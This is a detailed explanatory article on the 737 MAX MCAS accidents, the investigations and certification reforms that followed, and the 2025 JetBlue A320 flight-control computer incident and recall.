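| Command | Position after MCAS | Position after the pilot trims | Greatest distance from trim |
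|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Second | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Third | 0, at the stop | 0.4 | 5.5 |

The pilot can hold the nose up after the first command by pulling hard. About 23 seconds after that command began, the second exceeds what the elevator can balance. The real limit varies with speed and loading, and the pilot may run out of strength sooner. In simulator trials for the Indonesian investigation, one participant found the column "too heavy" after two full commands without any nose-up trim.

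A pilot who holds the switch until the column force disappears doesn't need to know these rates, because the absence of force means the aircraft is back in trim. The reset logic depended on pilots trimming this way. A pilot who uses short presses can think they are working, because each one makes the column a little lighter, even while the stabilizer moves steadily towards the stop.

### The column and the cutout switches

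On other 737s, pulling the column back interrupts any nose-down trim, because switches under the column detect the movement and cut the signal to the trim motor. MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing modified the first officer's switching module to disable this cutout whenever MCAS was active. As a result, pilots could not stop a false MCAS command by instinctively pulling back, as they could with other false trim commands.

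Two cutout switches on the central console could still stop MCAS. Moving either to CUTOUT removed power from the trim motor, which also disabled the pilots' electric trim switches. The crew then had to trim the aircraft by turning a large wheel beside the seats by hand. On the previous generation of 737, one of the two switches disabled automatic trim but left the pilots' own switches working, an option the MAX did not have.

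The crew also had to recognise the problem. The trim wheels turn whenever the stabilizer moves, including in normal manual flight when the Speed Trim System adjusts it. Whenever a pilot trimmed, MCAS stopped and paused for five seconds afterwards, so the stabilizer did not move continuously, as pilots expect in a runaway.

Extending the flaps would also have stopped MCAS, but a crew had to know about the function to think of this.

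### The flight before the first accident

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX after repeated faults in the captain's speed and altitude displays. The replacement sensor read about 21° too high. A repair shop in Florida had worked on the replacement a year earlier, using a test instrument with a mode that could introduce the same error into both the sensor's electrical outputs. The two outputs agreed, so comparing them could not expose the fault.

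The installation test should have revealed the sensor's error. When investigators later ran the test on a sensor with a known error of about 33°, the readings were clearly wrong. The engineer in Denpasar had not recorded any readings. He gave KNKT photographs of the test display, but they showed a different aircraft.

That evening, the aircraft flew to Jakarta with the left stick shaker active throughout. After the flaps came up and the autopilot disengaged, MCAS began trimming nose-down and the crew trimmed back. The captain asked an off-duty pilot in the cockpit for help, and together they disabled the system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The recorder shows that the trim stopped responding at about 10,000 feet, when the crew used the cutout switches. At about 17,000 feet they restored power, MCAS started again,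 and they switched it off for the rest of the flight. They trimmed by hand for more than an hour before landing.

This crew had found the remedy without having heard of MCAS, but the next crew did not learn what they had done. The captain's log entry mentioned speed and altitude readings that disagreed and a warning light for the system that controls column feel, but it left out the stick shaker and the cutout switches. The captain filed a separate report outside office hours, and the airline did not process it until the next day. An engineer in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure lines, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft at 2:30 in the morning.

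An "AOA DISAGREE" alert should have appeared on the displays, and its maintenance task would have led engineers to check the sensor. But the software showed the alert only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not bought.

### Lion Air Flight 610

The same aircraft took off from Jakarta for Pangkal Pinang on 29 October with 189 people on board. The left stick shaker activated at 06:20:35 local time, as the nose wheel lifted off the runway. The two pilots' displays showed different airspeeds and altitudes. The captain, who was flying, asked for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed.

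At 06:22:33 the flaps finished retracting. Automatic trim then ran for ten seconds and moved the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The captain asked for the flaps again and trimmed nose-up, but the aircraft still lost about 600 feet. Extending the flaps disabled MCAS, and the aircraft was much easier to fly for more than two minutes. At 06:25:13 the flaps began to retract again. The voice recorder captured no discussion of why, and there is no evidence that the crew had connected the flaps with the trim.

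MCAS then activated 21 times in a little over five minutes while the captain was flying. He countered it each time, usually getting the stabilizer back above 5 units. The durations in KNKT's narrative add up to roughly 95 seconds of nose-down trim and 120 seconds of nose-up, which almost cancel out at the rates above. The captain did not know MCAS existed and was trimming mostly by feel, with the stick shaker active and the controller issuing new headings.

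Meanwhile the first officer looked for the unreliable airspeed checklist. He first reported that he couldn't find it, then found it almost a minute later and read it aloud between radio calls. Neither pilot turned to the checklist for a runaway stabilizer. At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. According to *What The Lion Air Report Tells Us About MAX* (2019), the captain didn't mention that the aircraft was difficult to control or that he had needed to keep trimming nose-up.

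| MCAS activation began | Nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim | Stabilizer position | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | From 5.4 to 3.5 units | |
| 06:31:15 | 3 seconds | 1 second, then 4 seconds | Down to 2.9, then up to 3.4 | 65 pounds |
| 06:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 pounds |
| 06:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 93 pounds |
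| 06:31:53 | Until the recording ended | None | Near 0 | |

The first officer twice said that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was asking the controller to keep other traffic clear, answered that it was okay. The flight data recorder stopped at 06:31:54, and the aircraft hit the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died.

In under a minute, MCAS applied 23 seconds of nose-down trim, and the first officer countered with 10 seconds of nose-up trim. He was also pulling harder and harder on the control column, which would have stopped most false trim commands on an earlier 737.

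### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

On 10 March 2019, another MAX left Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people on board. By then Boeing and the FAA had told operators to treat uncommanded nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer and use the cutout switches. The 29-year-old captain had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The 25-year-old first officer had 361 hours in total.

The times and trim positions below come from EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the Ethiopian investigators' final report.

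| Local time | What happened | Stabilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 08:38:44 | The left vane's reading began to go wrong and soon reached 74.5°, against about 15° on the right. The left stick shaker activated | About 5.6 units |
| 08:39:23 | The autopilot engaged at the third attempt and stayed on for 32 seconds | 4.6 |
| 08:40:00 | The flaps reached the up position, and MCAS trimmed nose-down for 9 seconds | 2.1 |
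| 08:40:14 | The captain trimmed nose-up for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 08:40:22 | MCAS activated again for about 7 seconds, and the captain trimmed nose-up for 9 seconds | 2.3 |
| 08:40:38 | The crew most likely moved the switches to CUTOUT | 2.3 |
| 08:40:43 | MCAS issued a third command, without effect | No response |
| 08:43:11 | With power restored, the crew made two brief nose-up trim inputs | 2.3 |
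| 08:43:21 | MCAS activated for the fourth time, for about 5 seconds | 1.0 |
| 08:43:44 | The recording ended | |

The first officer suggested the cutout switches, and the crew used them within 40 seconds of the first MCAS activation. But the stabilizer was still more than 2 units below where it had been before MCAS activated. For the next two and a half minutes, the crew had to pull with an average force of 94 pounds. The nose rose when both pilots pulled and fell when only one did.

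At 08:41:47 the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it was not and offered to try it manually. Nine seconds later he reported that this wasn't working either. AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance* notes that he could have meant either the manual trim wheel or the unpowered trim switch on his control wheel.

If the Ethiopian first officer was using the trim wheel, the aircraft's high speed made it harder to turn. The wheel drives a screw that moves the stabilizer, and the air loads on the screw grow with the square of airspeed. Pulling the column adds to these loads, because the raised elevator presses the stabilizer in the direction that resists nose-up trim. Pilots of early 737s learned to relax the column for a moment, let the nose drop, and turn the wheel while the load was lower. The Ethiopian crew had little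 room to do this because they were only a few thousand feet above the ground and could barely hold the nose up.

The engines were still near take-off thrust. The aircraft was flying at 332 knots when the crew used the cutout switches, and 43 seconds later it passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. The autothrottle would normally have changed to climb thrust, but the false vane reading had also corrupted the left airspeed. The flight management computer detected the difference between the left and right airspeeds and stopped sending commands to the autothrottle. The only sign of this was that a mode label did not change. The pilots could have pulled the thrust levers back themselves, but the stick shaker was warning them of a stall, and the usual response to a stall includes maintaining speed.

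The crew then restored power to the trim. They could have used it to raise the nose, but they pressed the trim switch only briefly, and MCAS activated again five seconds after the last press. The nose fell from 0.5° above the horizon to 7.8° below it in three and a half seconds. At the end of the recording the aircraft was more than 40° nose-down at about 500 knots, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

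### The dispute over the crews

In its report, Indonesia's KNKT found fault with both the aircraft and the people who flew and maintained it. It considered the design and certification of MCAS inadequate and said the crew had not managed the alerts, repeated trimming and radio calls effectively. According to the contributing factors reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the crew's difficulties were partly due to weaknesses in manual flying, checklist use and communication that had already appeared in training. The first officer's records list difficulty with manual control in 2016 and a wrong understanding of stall recovery in 2017.

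In findings quoted by AirInsight, KNKT called the crew's delay in using the trim switches "understandable" because they reacted to the growing force on the column and first countered it by pulling. Boeing had assumed in its hazard assessment that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds, and had never let MCAS move the stabilizer to its full limit in simulator tests.

According to the Ethiopian report, the single probable cause was MCAS's repeated nose-down commands after a false angle-of-attack reading, and the activation was unrecoverable. The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but objected to the word "unrecoverable", arguing that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures they had. According to AIN (2022), the NTSB said that enough nose-up electric trim would have kept the column forces manageable, even after the crew used the cutout switches.

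The recorded trim rates support this. When the crew cut the power, the stabilizer was at 2.3 units. Holding the switch for about 12 more seconds would have returned it to 4.6 units, where it was when MCAS started, and MCAS could not have interfered while the captain held the switch. The pilots would then have had to hold far less force and would have had less need for the trim wheel.

It is harder to say that the crew should have known this. Boeing's bulletin mentioned in a note that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the column force before moving the cutout switches, but the note did not warn that they might otherwise be unable to move the manual trim wheel. The crew quickly took the central step of the procedure, cutting out the trim, at the first officer's suggestion. Their failure to reduce thrust is easier to criticise, since both pilots commented on the speed and they had more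 than two minutes to act.

France's BEA objected instead that the Ethiopian report neglected the crew's performance. It thought that poor actions and coordination had contributed to the accident even before MCAS first activated. The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot while the stick shaker was active, and the crew retracted the flaps without resolving the disagreement between their instruments. Leaving the flaps out would have kept MCAS inactive, though nobody had given crews that as a reason to leave them out.

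The investigators also disagreed about the sensor. The Ethiopian report lists earlier electrical and flight control faults on the aircraft and says that a bird strike could not explain them. The NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the vane. The flight record seems to support the NTSB's conclusion. The sensor reading jumped within a second, and about four seconds later the crew received an anti-ice caution, which they eventually traced to the left vane. Losing the vane would also have broken its heater. Earlier faults elsewhere on the aircraft don't rule out a bird strike.

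Ethiopia did not include the American comments in its report, so the NTSB (2022) published them itself, an unusual step. Both countries had an interest in the outcome, since Ethiopia owned the airline and the United States was home to Boeing and to the regulator that had certified the aircraft. France, though home to Airbus, had less at stake, so its criticism of the crew is harder to dismiss as a defence of Boeing.

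### What Boeing disclosed

Neither the flight manual nor the training for the pilots of Lion Air 610 mentioned MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the omission. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its language is severe, but it draws on about 600,000 pages of records, many of them Boeing's.

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the FAA required such training. In 2013, Boeing staff recorded their concern that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to the Speed Trim System.

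In March 2016, around the time Boeing approved the larger version of MCAS, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA group responsible for training whether the manual could leave MCAS out. He wrote that it operated far outside the normal envelope. The group agreed, believing MCAS was still the limited high-speed function. That November he told a colleague that he had seen MCAS activate at low speed in a simulator and had unknowingly misled the regulator. In January 2017 he again asked the FAA to omit MCAS from the manual. Prosecutors later charged him with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

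Engineers and test pilots in other parts of the FAA knew more, having seen some of the changes, but Boeing had presented the function in pieces to different offices, and no single office put together a complete account of it. The committee also found that Boeing had not told the FAA about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic.

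Boeing also did not tell the FAA or its customers about the missing disagreement alert until after the Lion Air accident. In 2017, within months of the first deliveries, it had discovered that a software error made the alert work only for the roughly 20% of airlines that had chosen the optional indicator. It decided that the alert was not necessary for safety and planned to correct the software in 2020. The alert would not have stopped MCAS, and its checklist contained no action for the crew, but it could have shown the Lion Air engineers in Jakarta which fault to look for.

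Boeing's first bulletin after that accident described the symptoms and the cutout procedure but did not name MCAS. A message to operators a few days later did. The NTSB therefore called Ethiopia's finding about missing documentation misleading, since airlines had already had the information for four months. That correction is fair for the second accident, but Africanews (2022) reported that the head of the Ethiopian investigation still blamed Boeing for failing to disclose the problems with MCAS early enough.

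The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second accident, when satellite data and wreckage suggested a link with the first. During the 20-month grounding, Boeing rewrote the software to compare readings from both angle-of-attack vanes and limit MCAS to one activation for each high angle-of-attack event.

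## The 737 MAX redesign and the rules on pilot reaction time

On 18 November 2020 the FAA cleared the 737 MAX to return to service with new flight control software. Boeing kept MCAS because the aircraft still needed it to meet the rules on column force. The redesign reduced the function's authority over the stabilizer, returning some of it to the pilots and giving some to a second computer.

### The revised MCAS

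Each flight control computer now receives the angle of attack from both vanes. If the two readings differ by more than 5.5°, MCAS does not act. The FAA says this threshold allows for sensor tolerances and brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. The readings differed by about 21° on the Lion Air aircraft and 59° on the Ethiopian one, so the comparison would have disabled MCAS on both flights.

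MCAS now also requires the measured angle of attack to rise from below its threshold to above it after the flaps are up and the aircraft is in manual flight. Even without the comparison of the two sensors, this condition would probably have stopped MCAS from activating on both accident flights. The left vane was already reading far too high when the flaps came up, so its reading would not have crossed the threshold.

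MCAS can also act only once for each high-angle event. Pressing the trim switch now pauses the command without resetting the function, and the total nose-down movement during one event cannot exceed 2.5°. In the earlier example of an aircraft in trim at 5.5 units, MCAS could now move the stabilizer no lower than 3.0 units, which the elevator can balance, and short presses on the switch would help instead of triggering another command. When the angle of attack falls again, MCAS reverses only the movement it has made since the pilot last trimmed.

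A vane that swings up and down could still send a false signal that looks like one event after another, so Boeing added a filter that selects a middle value. Boeing also set a limit on stabilizer position, beyond which the software stops both MCAS and the Speed Trim System so that the pilot can still control pitch with the column alone.

These changes make a false activation much less likely and much less harmful, but also make MCAS less available. If the vanes disagree, the computers disable MCAS and the rest of the Speed Trim System until the end of the flight, according to FAA text quoted in *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, an unsigned paper on the US Senate Commerce Committee's website. The crew sees a "SPEED TRIM FAIL" alert, which requires no action. From then on, the column is lighter in the conditions for which Boeing designed MCAS, and the same vane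 fault may also give the crew false airspeeds and a false stick shaker warning.

The FAA accepted this loss after tests showed that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules with and without MCAS. Airbus similarly designed the A330's angle-of-attack limit to switch off when airspeed readings conflict, but an A330 crew loses more because that limit prevents a stall, whereas MCAS only changes how the controls feel as the aircraft approaches one.

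Comparing the two vanes also fails to detect a fault when both freeze at the same normal angle, as on the Lufthansa A321. On a MAX, this would not set off MCAS, because the reading would never cross the threshold, but it would also keep MCAS inactive in a real approach to a stall.

### Safe flight without a prompt crew

The FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system be "not dependent on the timeliness of the flightcrew performing a non-normal procedure." The crew may still have a checklist to complete, but the aircraft must remain controllable if they are slow to start it.

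The agency had reasoned differently in November 2018, when it studied the recorder data from the flight before the Lion Air accident, whose crew had stopped MCAS with the cutout switches. It concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the failure could diagnose it and handle it using existing procedures. It then ordered airlines to give crews a revised procedure. The evidence was thin because it came from a single crew, which also had an off-duty pilot helping in the cockpit. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew followed the central step of the procedure and still crashed.

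The new principle led to a change unrelated to angle of attack. While reviewing the redesign, Boeing and the FAA found that a fault inside a flight control computer, possibly in a single integrated circuit, could move the stabilizer the wrong way. They judged this extremely remote, but a pilot would have had to intervene promptly if it occurred. Boeing added a monitor that works across the two computers and can shut down a false trim command, which protects the pilots' control of the aircraft without relying on them to notice the fault in time.

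The Senate paper argues that the original aircraft broke the rules, which require any failure that prevents safe flight to be extremely improbable. The FAA described the fault as "extremely remote", which is one class more likely. The paper attributes the error to assuming unreasonably short pilot response times. The paper is unsigned, but its argument follows from the FAA's description if a late response would have led to a crash.

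The principle covers only the stabilizer. A failed vane can still corrupt airspeed and altitude readings and set off alerts that the crew has to sort out. Boeing wrote or revised eight procedures, and the FAA required US airline pilots to complete special training, including flight training, before they flew the MAX. Boeing had designed the aircraft partly to avoid such a requirement. The FAA also called for analysis and tests of the force needed to turn the manual trim wheel, and found the force acceptable up to the maximum operating speed. The Ethiopian aircraft passed that speed less than a minute after its crew switched off the electric trim.

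### Where the four seconds came from

The original hazard assessment relied heavily on pilots responding quickly. Boeing classed a false MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", and kept that rating in 2016 after extending MCAS to low speeds. If it had chosen "catastrophic", the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic would have barred it from making MCAS depend on one angle-of-attack vane.

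Boeing based the rating on four assumptions, which the US National Transportation Safety Board lists in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise a false input and could counter it by moving the controls in the usual way, without a specific procedure, and that doing so would take no exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately relieve any extra force on the controls, for example by trimming, and that they would follow the memorised steps for the failure. Boeing told the board that it used these assumptions for the flight controls of all its models.

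An FAA circular on flight testing allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would trim away a control force at once. On the two accident flights, the captains let the first MCAS command run for its full nine or ten seconds.

The usual figures for recognition and reaction also came from flight testing. Under FAA guidance, test pilots wait before responding to a deliberate malfunction, allowing at least one second for recognition and one to three seconds for reaction. Because test pilots know the malfunction is coming, the delay is meant to make them behave a little more like airline pilots.

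In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of the FAA and nine foreign regulators, reported that manufacturers seemed to have turned this guidance into a design assumption that an airline pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), a study by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body, includes the panel's findings. The three seconds that Indonesian investigators attributed to Boeing match the upper figure for reaction alone.

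The panel found no studies that supported the FAA's figures, and several that suggested pilots take longer to react. In FAA experiments, private and other general aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise a malfunction and respond. In a 2013 NASA study of working airline pilots, Casner, Geven and Williams also measured much longer times than the guidance gave, even for events the pilots expected. On a routine flight, an airline pilot does not expect a failure or know which one will occur.

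MCAS moves the stabilizer by 0.27° per second, so a pilot who responds after four seconds faces about 1.1° of unwanted trim. After nine seconds, the unwanted trim is almost 2.5°, which is the full command. The slower pilot therefore needs more than twice as much trim to recover and has to pull harder in the meantime.

The panel recommended that the FAA set recognition and reaction times from scientific studies that allow for surprise and for the conditions of airline flying. It also doubted that three seconds of trim movement, the basis of a certification test for out-of-trim flight, was long enough for cases where an automatic system moves the trim and the pilot has to notice and stop a runaway.

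### The alerts that Boeing left out

Boeing's simulator tests also did not reproduce the failure that would cause a false activation in service, a weakness that a longer reaction time would not have corrected. Boeing imitated the activation by moving the stabilizer at the rate and for the duration of an MCAS command. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop.

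On the accident flights, the false vane reading also set off the stick shaker and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The Ethiopian crew received a master caution as well. The NTSB found that neither the simulator tests nor the part of the safety analysis it reviewed included these effects. Boeing had tested whether pilots could recognise a runaway stabilizer when it was the only problem, but the accident crews had to pick it out from several others, some of which had their own checklists and began before MCAS activated.

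The board found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew of the earlier Lion Air flight, which landed safely, used the cutout switches only after several MCAS commands. The board compared the accidents with Air France Flight 447, where a series of failure messages had not helped the crew match the fault to the right procedure.

It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect a pilot's response, and made seven recommendations to the FAA:

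1. Require Boeing to reconsider every MAX safety assessment that assumed immediate and correct pilot action, taking account of all the alerts a failure could produce, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary.
2. Require the same of manufacturers for all other airliners certified in the United States.
3. Tell foreign regulators about the second recommendation and encourage them to consider it.
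4. Develop reliable methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to serious failures.
5. Write those methods into the regulations and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions that existing guidance permits.
6. Develop design standards for diagnostic systems that show pilots more clearly what has failed and what to do first.
7. Require such systems on airliners.

Work on one aircraft could meet the first recommendation, and the FAA's review of the MAX partly did so. In 2020, two-person crews that included airline pilots of varying experience flew the revised aircraft in an engineering simulator. The fourth to seventh recommendations needed research into a long-standing problem before anyone could write a rule. In 1996 an FAA team had warned that secondary alerts could hide the primary failure. In 2002 a joint study by the FAA and industry reported that no method existed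 for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular design.

### The rules since 2020

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires applicants for new or amended airliner certificates to use realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. The assumptions must be based on tests, analysis or other technical validation and reflect the scientific consensus. The requirement applies only after the FAA has issued regulations based on an expert review, and the act sets no fixed date for it to take effect.

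The act also requires manufacturers to disclose any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and any poor handling quality that they correct with software. Both requirements would cover MCAS. Manufacturers must also report later design changes that materially alter what they disclosed. This addresses Boeing's failure to explain to the whole FAA how MCAS had expanded.

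The FAA has carried out this part through interim policy. Its *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, a notice signed on 24 March 2026, extends guidance first issued in 2023 and states that work on the binding rule is still under way. The notice does not have the force of law, but older regulations already require manufacturers to submit much of the same information.

The FAA published the final system safety rule on 27 August 2024. It sets common criteria for assessing aircraft systems, including flight controls. The accompanying circular still allows a manufacturer to rely on the crew to act in time, so the principle that the FAA applied to the MAX's stabilizer has not become a general rule for airliners.

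The rules are still weak on what counts as a pilot reacting "in time". Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the FAA had set itself a deadline of the end of 2025 to issue revised guidance on pilot reaction times. It is unclear whether the agency had done so by December 2026.

A single new number for pilot response time might not help much. Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, reviewed the research for the FAA and found that the more specific a result is, such as the seconds a pilot takes in a given situation, the less it applies elsewhere. They wanted experts to interpret such figures for each system and its operating conditions, and they listed the assessment of manufacturers' response-time assumptions as a research gap. Their finding makes the act's requirement for scientific consensus harder to meet,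 because experts may agree that four seconds is too short without agreeing on a replacement.

Similarly, GAMA's 2023 study proposed measuring response times with representative pilots in realistic conditions, including surprise, and using the results to refine the design. This would be better than applying one figure to every failure. The international panel had asked the FAA to establish the times, but GAMA wanted industry to develop the method, which a regulator's circular could then cite. Manufacturers have the simulators and know their own systems, but they have a commercial interest in results that don't require a redesign.

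The choice of test pilots could affect those results considerably. The 2020 act required the FAA to make manufacturers use airline pilots with different levels of experience in operational evaluations. A later GAMA paper, *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation*, notes that guidance still lacks detailed criteria for choosing a representative group and offers best practices for doing so.

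Progress on alerts has been slower. In October 2024, five years after the NTSB asked for design standards, advisers on human factors were still urging that the research begin as soon as possible. They expected the work to take several years (FAA, 2024).

Congress also exempted the MAX from a stricter alerting requirement. The 2020 act had required a modern crew alerting system on newly certified airliners, and the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions, did not have one. According to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*, a December 2022 law let the FAA certify both without replacing their older alerting systems. In return, Boeing must pay to equip every MAX with an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

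### A third source made of software

The European regulator, EASA, had pressed Boeing for a third source of angle-of-attack data. The additional source is software rather than a third vane. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors that check whether each of the two existing vanes is working properly. As the aircraft lifts off, a working vane's reading should briefly swing high, then settle near zero once the aircraft has gained speed. A bird strike may make a vane's reading jump to a very high value and cut the electric current to its heater.

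If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and an "AOA FAIL" message shows the pilots whether the left or right vane has failed. The 2020 software could detect that the vanes disagreed but could not identify the faulty one, so it had to disable MCAS. These checks can identify it by comparing a vane's movement with how a vane should move. The Ethiopian vane's sudden jump matches the pattern for a bird strike, and the Lion Air vane would not have settled near zero.

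Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous generation of 737 for vane failures. They concluded that the monitors would have caught every one. This is good evidence that the monitors catch the kinds of failure that have already happened to 737s, but engineers who know the past failures can design checks to fit them. Boeing did not report how often the monitors would reject a healthy vane. The three checks it described also might not catch two vanes that freeze together at a normal angle later in the climb.

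EASA accepted the design. According to FlightGlobal, the agency acknowledged that it had "no formal requirement" for a third sensor and considered the revised system more robust even with two sensors. It also noted that some of the speed trim function might be lost.

The other improvement is a switch that turns off the stick shaker. Canada's regulator demanded it in 2020 because constant noise and vibration make it harder for pilots to fly and to work through a checklist. The new monitors should prevent most false activations, so Boeing treats the switch as a backup for faults they miss.

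The switch also lets pilots silence a genuine stall warning. The 737 has no hard limit to prevent a stall if they do, and a crew that has had one false alarm may be too quick to dismiss the next. On Malaysia Airlines Flight 124, the crew received contradictory speed warnings, but the stick shaker warning at the top of the climb was probably genuine. Even so, a stick shaker that runs throughout a flight cannot warn of a new danger, so a crew that has confirmed the fault loses little by turning it off.

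The FAA certified the 737 MAX 7 on 3 August 2026. The agency's statement (FAA, 2026) mentions updates to the aircraft's flight control software and alerting system but not the enhanced angle-of-attack system that Boeing was introducing on the MAX 10 (AIN, 2026). *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the MAX 10 received its certificate on 20 October with the new system included.

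That approval set two legal deadlines for the rest of the fleet. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) sets them out. From October 2027, one year after the MAX 10's approval, the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to any MAX whose design lacks both improvements. From October 2029, no MAX may fly without them, so airlines may fly MAXs with only the 2020 changes until almost eleven years after the Lion Air accident. Boeing plans to fit the system to all new MAXs and offer a retrofit for those in service, but the FAA still has to certify the changes on the other models.

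## The 2025 JetBlue pitch-down and the A320 computer recall

On 30 October 2025, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark as JetBlue Flight 1230 pitched down without a command from its crew. It was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air. Investigators suspected a fault inside a flight control computer, whereas on Qantas Flight 72 the computers had received false data from another unit. Four weeks later, regulators ordered airlines to modify about 6,000 aircraft before flying them again.

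The pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to BEA's short notice *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. The autopilot stayed engaged throughout. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings as reproduced by the independent search site NTSB Reports (2025). Of the 124 people on board, 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa and landed without further trouble.

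Some early accounts were far more alarming. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025), a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one participant quoted a website's claim that the aircraft had lost 26,700 feet in ten minutes, apparently with the crew unable to stop it. That averages about 2,700 feet per minute, an ordinary rate of descent towards an airport, so the figure almost certainly refers to the descent during the diversion.

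A loss of 100 feet can still injure people if it happens quickly. If the aircraft lost that height in 4.5 seconds, accelerating downwards for the first half of that time and slowing its descent for the second, the load factor would have averaged about 0.4 g in the first half. People leave their seats only below 0 g, but the load factor probably varied and could briefly have fallen far below the average.

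### What the ELAC does

The A320 has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), made by the French company Thales. They turn commands from the sidestick or the autopilot into movements of the elevators and ailerons. They also apply the control laws, including most of normal law's hard limits. ELAC 2 normally controls the elevators and stabilizer, and ELAC 1 controls the ailerons.

Like the A330's flight control computers, each ELAC has two channels that check each other's calculations. If ELAC 2's channels disagree for too long, ELAC 1 takes over control of the elevators. If neither ELAC is available, a spoiler elevator computer can control them.

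The computers may have no way to determine which of two conflicting sensors is correct, but if two channels conflict, the system can stop using both and switch to another computer. Comparing the channels still has two weaknesses. It needs a short delay so that harmless differences don't shut down a good computer, and a false command can reach the elevator during that delay. It also works only if the channels are independent, because two channels that use the same corrupted value can produce the same wrong result.

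JetBlue's report to the FAA, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, gives the fault message as "F/CTL ELAC 2 PITCH FAULT". The airline's technical staff used flight recorder data to identify ELAC 2 as the cause, and mechanics replaced it. The message is consistent with elevator control passing to ELAC 1. The autopilot sends its commands through the ELACs, so it could probably correct the pitch-down only once a healthy computer was controlling the elevators.

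### How radiation can corrupt a command

In a press statement on 28 November, Airbus (2025) said that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls." Its *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), sent to airlines the same day, described a vulnerability to solar flares in one hardware version of the computer, the ELAC B, when it ran software version L104. The vulnerability affected neither the ELAC B with earlier software nor the ELAC E, another hardware version.

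Computers store numbers as bits, each either 0 or 1. A high-energy particle that strikes a memory cell or processor can flip a bit, an error engineers call a single event upset. In a common eight-bit format, 00000001 represents 1. Flipping the first bit gives 10000001, which represents −127. If that number were an elevator command, a small movement would become a large one in the opposite direction. The particle may do no lasting damage, in which case the computer can pass every test afterwards.

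Engineers have known about this hazard for decades. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, software safety consultant Daniels (2026) explains the usual defences. Error-correcting memory can repair a flipped bit, but it does not protect data inside the processor itself. Radiation-hardened chips are bigger, heavier and slower, and airliners do not use them. The main defence is redundancy, because a particle normally affects only one channel. Bit flips are therefore easier to guard against than ice, which can block several probes at once.

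Software can add another layer of protection. Daniels worked on the Airbus A380's landing gear system, whose software kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits inverted. If a particle corrupted one copy, the software could detect the difference and restore the value from the others.

Daniels guesses that L104 introduced functions that the other channel did not check, and that the software did not protect their data well enough. This would explain why the previous version was safe on the same hardware, which radiation alone cannot. Responsibility for the software is also unclear. According to the mailing-list discussion, Thales told Reuters that the function in question depended on software outside its responsibility.

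### Radiation, a switchover or both

According to the BEA notice, the pitch-down "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover." This doesn't necessarily contradict Airbus. A particle could have corrupted data in ELAC 2, causing a false elevator command that ended when ELAC 1 took over. Or ELAC 2 could have dropped out for some other reason, and the switchover itself could have caused the pitch-down, for instance if the two computers held different elevator commands at that moment.

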